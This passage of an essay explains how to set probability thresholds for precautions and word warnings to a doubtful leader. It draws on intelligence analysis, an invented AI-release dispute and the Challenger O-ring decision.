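p > C/(rL)

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, which assumes that the precaution works perfectly, so r is 1 and the threshold is C/L. *Predictability and economic value* traces this version to work by Ångström in 1922. For example, Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise somebody whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss to act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Felder and Mayrhofer (2018), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extended the medical version to treatments that sometimes fail. Here r accounts for such failures, so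 halving r doubles the probability needed to justify the precaution.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted a comparative risk assessment in the 1984 estimates, but that assessment did not include the cost of a precaution or how well it would work. Setting the threshold requires both. The leader often knows the cost when the specialist does not, so it is worth asking her for it early.

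### An invented example

In a made-up example, the test team gives a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and the leader gives 5%. Both agree that releasing a model with this capability would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and that delaying the release to add safeguards would prevent 80% of the loss.

If the delay costs 2, the threshold is 2/(0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. The estimates of 30% and 5% are both above it, so both sides should want the delay, and a meeting to settle which estimate is right would not change that.

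If the delay costs 10, perhaps because a large customer would leave, the threshold is 12.5%, and the team and the leader disagree about whether to delay. The team expects the delay to save 24, while the leader expects it to save only 4, so both are being reasonable given their beliefs.

The team could try to persuade the leader to raise their estimate of the probability that the model has the capability from 5% to more than 12.5%, or it could propose another test. Suppose the test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that do not (its false positive rate). If the leader's 5% estimate is right, 50 out of 1,000 models like this one have the capability, and 40 of those would test positive. So would 95 of the 950 models without it. A positive result would therefore be correct in 40 of 135 cases, or about 30% of the time.

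| | Team | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 5% |
| After a positive result | 77% | 30% |
| After a negative result | 9% | 1% |

Either result would settle the decision, because both their estimates would be above 12.5% after a positive result and below it after a negative one. A positive result would leave their estimates further apart than before, but they would agree to delay.

Both sides also have a reason to pay for the test. Of the leader's 1,000 models, she would delay the 135 that test positive, at a cost of 1,350. This would prevent a loss of 80 for each of the 40 dangerous models among them, saving 3,200. The net gain is 1,850, or about 1.9 per model, so she should approve any test that costs less than that per model. The test is worth about 2.1 to the team, because a negative result would spare it a delay it would otherwise have wanted. It would be worth about 6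 to someone who started at exactly the 12.5% threshold and could not decide. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, describes the same pattern in forecasts, which are most valuable to users whose threshold for acting equals the event's usual frequency.

A test cannot settle every dispute. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two limits for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should decide without testing if the probability is below the lower limit, where they should withhold treatment, or above the upper one, where they should treat, because no result would change their minds. In the invented example, the limits are about 1.8% and 39% if the test is free. A team that started at 50% would be at 18% after a negative result and would still want the delay.

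The two sides also need to agree on the test's error rates before they see the result. If the team believes that the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, a negative result lowers its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only to 22%. There also has to be time to run the test before the harm could occur. There usually is with an unreleased model, but there was not with the Iraqi divisions on the Kuwaiti border.

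A dissenter should therefore often ask for a test, or for a cheap precaution that the leader can reverse, before asking for agreement. Suppose the company could first release the model to a few trusted customers, which would cost 1 and prevent 30% of the loss. This is worth doing if the probability of the loss is above 3.3%, so a leader who puts it at 5% can approve the limited release without conceding that the team is right. If it prevented only 10% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10% and the leader should refuse, even though the cost is the same. Some AI developers have applied stronger safeguards for similar reasons, before they knew whether a model needed them.

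When both sides already support a precaution, the dissenter has no reason to make it depend on a test. If the full delay cost only 2, a negative result would start a dispute, because it would leave the team's estimate at 9% and the leader's at 1%, on opposite sides of the 2.5% threshold.

### Objections to weighing dangers this way

Anyone can lower the threshold by describing a bigger catastrophe. If the team claims that the loss would be 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for a delay costing 10 falls from 12.5% to 0.125%, and the leader's 5% estimate is then 40 times the threshold.

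L should be the average loss if the danger is real, not the worst imaginable one. If one dangerous model in 200 would cause a loss of 10,000, that possibility adds 50 to L and lowers the threshold to about 8%, which is still above the leader's 5%. It also helps to work out how large L would have to be to change the decision. At 5%, accepting a loss of 10 from the delay makes sense only if L is more than 250, and two people can debate whether L exceeds 250 without agreeing on its exact size. They should be equally careful to count the harm that the precaution might do, such as the harm to NATO in 1984 if it had delayed its missiles because of a bluff.

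None of this works well when the feared loss is something like human extinction. People disagree about whether any finite number could represent that loss, and the number they choose determines the answer.

Small probabilities are also unreliable. When the leader says 5%, she may only mean "unlikely", and if the real figure is 2%, even the delay costing 2 is a mistake. Lohn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, thinks a single probability is often the wrong way to describe the risks of AI, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star might be 1 in 3, but depending on the other three, it could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6.

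Lohn therefore suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. A leader would want both answers because, as Lohn shows, an estimate of 25% could come from somebody with firm evidence both ways or from somebody who is 99.6% ignorant and has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it.

She still has to decide, and the range helps mainly when she compares it with the threshold for acting. With the die, a precaution worth taking at 10% is worth taking however many stars the hidden sides have, and one that requires 80% is not worth taking even if every hidden side has a star. If the threshold is 40%, she should try to see another side. The range helps less when it runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, as it does for Lohn's expert who knows almost nothing. Lohn also warns that his two measures are not always the lower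 and upper limits of a probability, especially when experts contradict one another.

Precautions that are each worthwhile can add up to more than an organisation can bear. Suppose 20 teams a year each ask for a precaution that costs 2 and prevents 80% of a separate loss of 100, and each team estimates a 5% chance of its loss occurring. The precautions cost 40 in total and save 80 on average if the estimates are right. If the true probability is 1%, they save only 16. The estimates that reach a leader are probably too high on the whole, because teams that overestimate a danger are the most likely to raise it.

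She can tell whether the estimates are inflated from a record of many cases, as long as someone later establishes which of the dangers were real. Dangers rated at 5% should prove real about one time in 20, so a team whose 5% warnings were wrong 19 times out of 20 estimated accurately. The total harm from precautions can also grow faster than their number. A company may lose little from one short delay but lose its market after the tenth, so the tenth needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. Giving each precaution an expiry date at least stops old ones from piling up.

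### Checking one's own case

The dissenter may be wrong, and it is better to find out before the meeting. The invented team could begin by listing the assumptions behind its 30%, for example that the model had never seen the solution and that the replica resembles a real company's network. For each one, it should estimate what the probability would be if the assumption were false. The team should investigate any assumption that would bring the estimate below 12.5% if false, because the case for delay depends on it.

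The team should also write down before the test what would change its mind, since it is easy to find fault with a test after seeing an unwelcome result. It could promise to drop its request for the delay if the result is negative. The team estimates a 69% chance of a negative result, so it will probably have to drop the request.

Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques to reduce bias, including listing assumptions and naming such signs in advance. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American agencies strongly promote these techniques but have made little effort to learn whether they work.

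Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) several times. The analyst draws a table with the rival explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Later steps include checking how far the conclusion depends on a few critical pieces of evidence and listing what to watch for in future. The experiments show little or no overall benefit.

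In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the method (ACH) or to work in their own way. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as the language he spoke. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH picked the most probable tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others whose answers the researchers could score. Only 3 of the ACH group took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the others. ACH has no step for this, although how common something is should affect any judgement of how likely it is. Nine of the ACH group also reached a conclusion inconsistent with their own analysis.

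In a questionnaire after the task, the ACH group was much better at judging which clues helped to tell the tribes apart, but its probabilities were no more accurate. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, and scaling these down to 100% removed about a third of the average error. The analysts were fairly new, with 14 months' experience on average, and the puzzle supplied figures that real analysts seldom have. With only 50 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit or harm from the technique. Still, it suggests that a dissenter should ask which evidence would look different if the leader were right, and should check that the probabilities of the rival explanations add up to 100%.

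The evidence that it helps to list the reasons one might be wrong is also mixed. In *Insightful or wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in real cases. They were generally overconfident, and those who first listed reasons they might fail predicted no better. An earlier experiment had found that a similar exercise eliminated students' overconfidence about an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate that result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

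A premortem goes a little further by asking people to imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that participants in a 1989 experiment gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome, but that the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good. Advocates of premortems nevertheless often cite the experiment as showing that this approach makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame their imagined failure on bad luck and other things outside their control. A team that tries one on its own warning should therefore ask specifically for mistakes it could have made itself, such as running the test badly.

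## Wording a warning for a leader who doubts it

Once a team has found its real disagreement with the leader and checked its own case, it has to write the warning. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts official rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive's nine "tradecraft standards" cover matters such as describing sources, separating evidence from assumptions and considering other explanations. They would suit most technical teams, but ODNI did not write them for a reader who has already made up her mind.

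### What comes first

ODNI wants the main message at the front. For a dissenter, that message is the judgement and the decision it affects. The history of the testing can come later. The opening should also state how uncertain the judgement is, which the May 1984 estimate failed to do.

A warning to a doubtful leader is safer if it opens with both the team's estimate and hers, which at least shows her that the team was listening. If it opens with an unwelcome conclusion, she may read the rest looking for mistakes. The team could lay out the evidence first and let her reach the conclusion herself, but she may not read that far, and if she notices that the team is steering her, she has a new reason to distrust it.

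ODNI also requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from their earlier ones. After a year of contrary estimates, anyone warning in July 1990 of an Iraqi invasion needed to say what had changed. Otherwise, officials would have had to guess which analysts to believe.

### Words and numbers for probability

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled a National Intelligence Estimate of March 1951 on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. He and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates had called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board. They had all agreed to the phrase, but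 the odds they had in mind ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Vague words can also make a plan look safer than the people assessing it believe. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave it about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the general who wrote the report had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

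Kent proposed a short table that tied five phrases to rough odds, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). He wanted to use "possible" only for dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, and never with an adjective in front of it. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the table gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. He admitted this and said he deplored it.

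After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons in 2003, most intelligence organisations adopted scales like his, as Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, note. ODNI's has seven steps:

| ODNI's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

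In the invented dispute, this scale makes the dissent hard to see. The team's 30% is "unlikely", and the leader's 5% is on the border between "very unlikely" and "almost no chance". If the team followed ODNI's scale and wrote that the model was unlikely to have the capability, the leader would think the team agreed with her. The 12.5% threshold for delaying the release falls in the middle of "very unlikely", so that phrase would not help her decide either. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it improbable sounds far more negative than the writer intends.

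Organizations also set different thresholds for "likely." The term starts at 55% for ODNI, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 60% for NATO and 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

Readers often ignore the scale anyway. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each phrase meant. Some had no guidance, some could consult the IPCC's table, and others saw the numbers beside the words in the sentence. The last group came closest to the intended meaning, and later studies, one covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same. The table alone helped only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Readers also underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones. Wintle,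 Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ODNI's own terms on 924 people online, and putting numbers in the text helped there too.

A word like "likely" may add nothing to a warning that already gives a number. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read "likely", some "60%–90%", and some both. The numbers worked better than the word alone, and adding the word to them brought no further benefit. In an earlier medical study that they describe, patients overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment much more when they read "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone.

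All these experiments measured whether readers understood the writer's probability, and most of the readers had no stake in the answer. A leader with a policy to defend might misunderstand vague words more, because she can read her own view into them. Professional knowledge does not prevent the confusion. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one thought that "triggering is likely" meant avalanches on 8 slopes in 100. Some of them may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. If so, they were using "likely" to express how worried people should be rather than how often avalanches happen.

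A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls ODNI's scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and points out that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call. But the same writer says that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale and then takes only a few words to add, in brackets, that this means less than 30% of the time.

### Whether leaders and analysts use numbers well

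Giving the chances in percentages instead of words may make officials less willing to act, although critics worry that numbers make weak evidence look solid and so encourage leaders to act rashly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this with fictional decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Half the readers saw the chances in words and half in percentages. Among 199 American and foreign officials, mostly military officers, average support for the rescue was 4.5 out of 7 with numbers and 5.3 with words. Support for waiting for more information was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. Numbers also reduced support for acting among 1,458 people online. In a separate group of 208 officials, the drop was only 0.1 and could have been chance.

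So numbers seem to make readers more cautious, but in these scenarios the proposed action was the dangerous one. A leader who wants to release a model is in a similar position. If she instead sees the team's proposed delay as the risky action, because it may lose a customer, the same caution could make her less willing to delay.

The researchers also asked people to estimate probabilities themselves. The officials who answered in percentages were about 14% less accurate than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was concentrated among the worst performers and was not significant among the better half of the officials.

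Officials tend to give probabilities that are too extreme. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries. Statements they rated 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. For example, half were asked the chances that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and half were asked the reverse. The average answers to such pairs of questions added up to 110%, rather than 100%. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved their scores, but on average those who read it would still have done better by answering 50% to every question.

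Friedman advises officials to treat a judgement that feels 90% certain as closer to 60%, and one that feels like 10% as closer to 40%. The second half of this advice is dangerous for rare threats. Nearly a third of the "10%" statements in his surveys were true, but if only 5 border crises in 100 end in invasion, an analyst who raised every low estimate to 40% would mostly produce false alarms. His officials were also answering quick survey questions, whereas Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their real work and found the analysts underconfident. A team that has a record of its own past forecasts should therefore use it to correct its estimates.

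### Saying how good the evidence is

Analysts often label a judgement with high, moderate or low confidence to show how far they trust the evidence. ODNI forbids them to put this label in the same sentence as a probability, because "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" leaves readers unsure whether the confidence or the probability is high. The rule has not ended the confusion. A National Intelligence University paper, based on information up to April 2019, describes agencies that disagree about what the levels mean and seem to choose "moderate" by default. It also gives an example in which analysts judge an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because evidence too weak to trust cannot make anything almost certain.

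A dissenter can drop the label and describe the evidence. In Kent's example, an officer is giving a briefing on a new airfield. He knows from photographs where it is and how long the runway is. He infers from the aircraft parked there that it is almost certainly military. He also predicts that its owners will probably lengthen the runway, but he has hardly any evidence for this. If he presents all three claims without distinguishing them, a listener who doubts the prediction may come to doubt the photographs as well.

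### Leading with losses

If the leader thinks the capability is real but harmless, the team should begin with the harm. In the invented dispute, the leader's objection is about the probability, so beginning with the harm would not address it. The warning should still state the harm, preferably next to the cost of the precaution, because she has to compare the two.

Mandel and Irwin cite earlier experiments in which people were worse at telling probability words apart when the words described a bad outcome, such as a failure, than a good one. Warnings are nearly always about bad outcomes, which is another reason to use numbers in them.

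Probability words can also carry advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. "There is some chance that the model can do this" and "it is doubtful that the model can do this" could both describe 30%, but the first sounds like a reason to wait and the second like permission to go ahead. The team can avoid choosing between them by giving both numbers, a 30% chance that the model can do this and a 70% chance that it cannot.

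### Stating the leader's own view

The team should describe the leader's position in terms she would accept as her own, and include the best evidence for it. ODNI requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge contrary information, and here the most important alternative is what the leader believes. If the team does not know why she doubts the assessment, it should ask her before writing. She may quote that evidence back at the team, but she probably knew of it already and would have noticed if the team had left it out.

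Tying the objection to something the leader wants also helps. Haass did this when he objected to an Israeli counter-attack because it could endanger the coalition, which everyone in the discussion was trying to hold together.

### Attaching a recommendation

ODNI does not let analysts shape an assessment to promote a policy. A leader who knows that the writer wants a delay will reasonably wonder whether the writer chose the 30% estimate to justify it. But engineers usually have to recommend something, and a warning without a proposal leaves the leader to work out the response alone, often in a hurry.

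The team can separate its assessment from its recommendation by giving the probability first and then, in a separate paragraph, the action it recommends and the threshold probability above which that action is worth taking. The leader can then reject the recommendation without disputing the assessment. Even an intelligence analyst could supply the threshold, since ODNI wants products to address the implications of a judgement.

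The team should also say how much the proposed action would help. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". As Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out, President Obama needed to know whether the extra soldiers would improve the chances of success enough to justify the cost, and McChrystal's report did not address this.

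### Who should deliver it

The messenger has to be able to answer questions that the memo does not cover. The British ambassador in 1984 could not, and his listeners stayed focused on his confusion. But the specialist who can answer may not know the leader. In July 1990, for example, Allen had the evidence, but Haass was the one with access. A team can send both the tester who ran the trials and a colleague whom the leader trusts. The colleague only has to think the warning deserves half an hour of the leader's time, even if he or she disagrees with it.

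Someone with nothing to gain from the precaution is a better choice to deliver the warning than someone who has wanted it for years. Someone who used to share the leader's view and can explain what changed their mind is better still. These suggestions come from a handful of episodes, most of which became famous because the warning failed, so they are more reliable about what goes wrong than about what works.

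The wording of the messenger's earlier forecasts also matters. In two experiments, Collins and Mandel found that when an event rated as improbable happened after all, forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. The reverse was true when the event did not happen, and the format made no difference for events rated as probable. A dissenter who warns of a 30% danger is rating it as improbable, and so cannot know in advance which format will better protect their credibility.

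### A poor memo and a better one

Suppose the test team has one page and the leader will decide on Friday. This is the poor version:

> Subject: URGENT, serious cyber risk<br>
> We are extremely concerned about Friday's release. Recent tests indicate a serious possibility that the model could carry out devastating attacks on company networks. Cyberattacks have already closed hospitals, and attacks by an AI system could be far worse. We have high confidence that this is likely to become a major problem. Management seems to think the result was a fluke, but it would be irresponsible to gamble with our customers' safety. The model must not be released until it has been proved safe. If something goes wrong, the record will show that we raised this.

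And this is the better one:

> We ask you to wait for one more test, which we can run by Thursday, before you decide on Friday. We think there is about a 30% chance that the model can break into a real company's network by itself, and you think it is about 5%. We agree that if it can, the harm would be about ten times the cost of a delay, and that a delay would prevent 80% of that harm. A delay is therefore worth its cost if the chance is above 12.5%, so the decision depends on which of us is closer. The model broke into our replica network in 6 of 20 runs without a tester's help. You think it had seen the solution in training. It may have, because the weaknesses we used are public, and this is the main reason our estimate is not higher. But in two of the six runs it took a route that we could not find in any published solution. The new test would use a different network with unpublished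 weaknesses. We expect it to catch 80% of models that have the ability and to flag 10% of those that do not. A positive result would raise our estimate to 77% and yours to about 30%. A negative result would lower ours to 9%, and we would withdraw our request for a delay. If the test runs late, we suggest releasing the model to a few trusted customers first, which costs a tenth as much as the delay and is worth doing even at your 5%. We have made only four estimates like this before, too few to show how accurate we are. The tester who ran the trials can meet you whenever suits you.

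The new subject line is a request that the leader can approve in a minute, whereas "URGENT" only shows her that the team is upset. The opening replaces "a serious possibility" with both estimates and explains why the difference matters. The better memo omits "High confidence that this is likely," which mixes the quality of the evidence with the probability, and describes the evidence instead. It also omits the hospitals because she never disputed the harm.

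In the poor memo, the team reduces her view to "a fluke" and calls it irresponsible, which turns a disagreement into an accusation. In the better one, the team gives her reason, concedes what is right about it and offers the one observation that counts against it. The team also drops the phrase "proved safe", because no test could prove that and she would have had to refuse. The new request includes a date, a fallback and a result that would make the team back down. The poor memo's closing threat about the record protected the team but did not help her decide.

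The better memo contains a lot of numbers, and a leader who dislikes them may dispute the 80% and never reach the request. With such a leader, the team should say most of this aloud and leave the page behind. The memo also assumes that she said 5%. If she only said "I doubt it", the team should ask her for a figure rather than invent one.

### When framing becomes manipulation

Every warning requires choices about order and emphasis. Those choices are manipulative if they would stop working once the leader learned why the team made them. She would not mind learning that the team put the request first to save her time, but she would mind learning that it wrote "serious possibility" so that she would imagine 60%, or that it presented the worst attack it could think of as a typical one.

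If a leader halves every estimate, a team that believes the risk is 30% could report 60% so that she ends up at 30%. This might work once, but repeated exaggeration will make her discount accurate warnings too if she keeps a record. Suppose the team regularly reports 30% when it believes 10%. About 2 of 20 such warnings will prove real, when she had reason to expect 6. She will learn to read the team's 30% as 10%, which is below the 12.5% threshold. When the team later believes 30% and says so, she will release the model. On the team's own figures, a delay would have prevented an expected loss of 24 and caused a loss of 10, so her mistake adds 14 to the expected loss.

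Claims of certainty are especially easy to prove wrong. In Friedman's surveys, officials who said a statement was certainly true or certainly false were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

A team can also mislead by understating. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Kent thought phrases like "serious possibility" appealed to writers partly because they sound definite while absolving the writer of responsibility. An analyst who writes that an attack "could" happen can claim to have been right whether or not it does. Kent also warned that reporting too many minor possibilities makes readers less alert, so they may not plan for the one that matters.

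## How the Challenger engineers presented their evidence in 1986

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, learned that the launch pad in Florida would be well below freezing overnight. That evening they advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the morning. Their own managers withdrew the advice before midnight. The next day a seal in one of the boosters failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

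The main record of the argument is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. It relies on what the participants said in the following weeks, when most of them had reputations to protect, and their accounts conflict on some points.

### Why cold mattered to the seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sat in grooves around each joint to keep burning gas in. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure bent the joint, so the gap that the rings had to close widened by up to 0.029 inches in about 0.6 seconds. The designers relied on the gas to push the first ring into the gap before it opened far.

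A warm O-ring springs back to its round shape as the gap widens, which helps keep the joint sealed, while a cold one stays flattened longer. In tests described by the Rogers Commission, a ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on Thiokol's seal team, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

If the first ring was slow to seal, hot gas could blow past and burn it, which engineers called blow-by. The second ring was a backup, but the same bending could lift it off the metal. Thiokol expected the second ring to work for the first 170 milliseconds and gave it only a slight chance after 330. Boisjoly feared that cold would delay the first ring until the second could no longer help.

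He had seen some evidence of this. In January 1985 a shuttle had launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. When he inspected the boosters afterwards, the grease between the two rings was jet black around nearly a third of one joint.

### The teleconference

The call began at about 8.45 pm Florida time. The Rogers Commission lists 34 participants at Thiokol's plant in Utah, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the launch site. The three groups could not see one another, so Thiokol faxed about 14 charts, some handwritten, and the discussion started before all the charts had arrived.

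Boisjoly took his first chart, unchanged, from an August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters. It stated his main worry about the second ring but, by his own account, also gave the reasons for continuing to fly. He then presented a new chart on how low temperatures would slow the seal. When somebody asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly the rings recovered.

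Thiokol had bench tests from 1985. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away, while at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. At 75°F the ring also lost contact, for 2.4 seconds, four times as long as the joint took to open. But most flights near that temperature had suffered no damage, so the tests could not show at what temperature the danger began.

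Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. The forecast for the scheduled launch time was about 26°F. The limit was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and Lund had no evidence that the seals would fail just below it.

NASA's engineers attacked the data, which officials later said "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Somebody pointed out that an October 1985 flight at 75°F also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more soot. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, argued that the second ring would be in position to seal if gas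 got past the first. Mulloy also complained that Thiokol wanted a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. He could not remember when he said this, and he doubted that the people in Utah had heard it.

Hardy said he was "appalled" but would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, also declined to recommend a launch. The engineers had won, as long as Thiokol kept to its position. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment, which Mulloy denied.

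The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, opened it by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Boisjoly testified that nobody had spoken in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

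The managers relied on tests in which a ring still sealed after testers had cut away 0.125 inches of it. The worst erosion in a joint of this type had been 0.053 inches, so the managers saw a comfortable margin. That margin measured how much damage a ring could take and still seal, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not move into place in time. In April 1985, a ring in a different type of booster joint had never sealed, and it eroded by 0.171 inches.

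At about 11 pm Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. An engineer in Utah who objected would have had to contradict his own vice president on an open line. Boisjoly also believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard him. NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for dissent.

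McDonald still opposed the launch, but he had argued against it in the room at the launch site while the line was muted. On the call, he had only asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point about the second ring, which Hardy took as support for launching. Around 11.30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. Neither Aldrich nor his superior, Jesse Moore, heard of Thiokol's objection before the launch.

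### The flights without damage

The people on the call compared only the flights whose O-rings had suffered damage. There were seven, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage seems to occur at any temperature in this list, which is why the blow-by at 75°F was such an effective objection. The pattern appears only when the 17 undamaged flights are included, as the Rogers Commission did afterwards:

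| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 (15%) |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the cutoff between the four coldest flights and the rest comes from the same data. All seven damaged flights landed safely, so the table shows that cold made damage more likely, but not how often damage would lead to disaster.

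In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at different temperatures. They fitted a curve to the whole flight record and combined it with an analysis of how damage could lead to failure. They put the probability at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. If those figures are right, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. The delay was therefore worthwhile unless it did more than 11% as much harm as losing a shuttle and its crew. NASA had already postponed the launch once on January 27, the day before it took place, because of crosswinds.

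These estimates are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, and the data cannot show whether the curve has the same shape at that temperature. In student coursework, Jackson fitted a similar model for 36°F, the air temperature when Challenger launched. It predicted damage to about four of the six main O-rings, but the 95% confidence intervals ran from one ring to all six. Even those intervals are valid only if the curve is correct. A University of Waterloo course sheet uses the 1989 article to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data, and the article is just as useful as a warning about extending a trend beyond the data.

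### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of information, argued in *Visual Explanations* that Thiokol's engineers were at fault for not presenting the risk in more convincing graphics. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* claims that Tufte's version of the chart would have removed every manager's doubts and saved the crew.

*Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996) rejected Tufte's charge. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the paper was right that the engineers were making a different argument. They said that the forecast temperature was far below the range in which the shuttle had flown. They had asked for the data they needed to explain the soot of January 1985 and had not received it, and they had warned that flying without an explanation could be catastrophic. No chart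 of flights at 53°F and above could show what would happen at 26°F. Boisjoly was also worried about blow-by, and some of the seven damaged flights had only erosion or heating.

A chart of all the flights would have answered the objection about blow-by at 75°F, but not Hardy's argument that the second ring would hold, because every damaged flight had returned safely. Some people at NASA also had little regard for statistics. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

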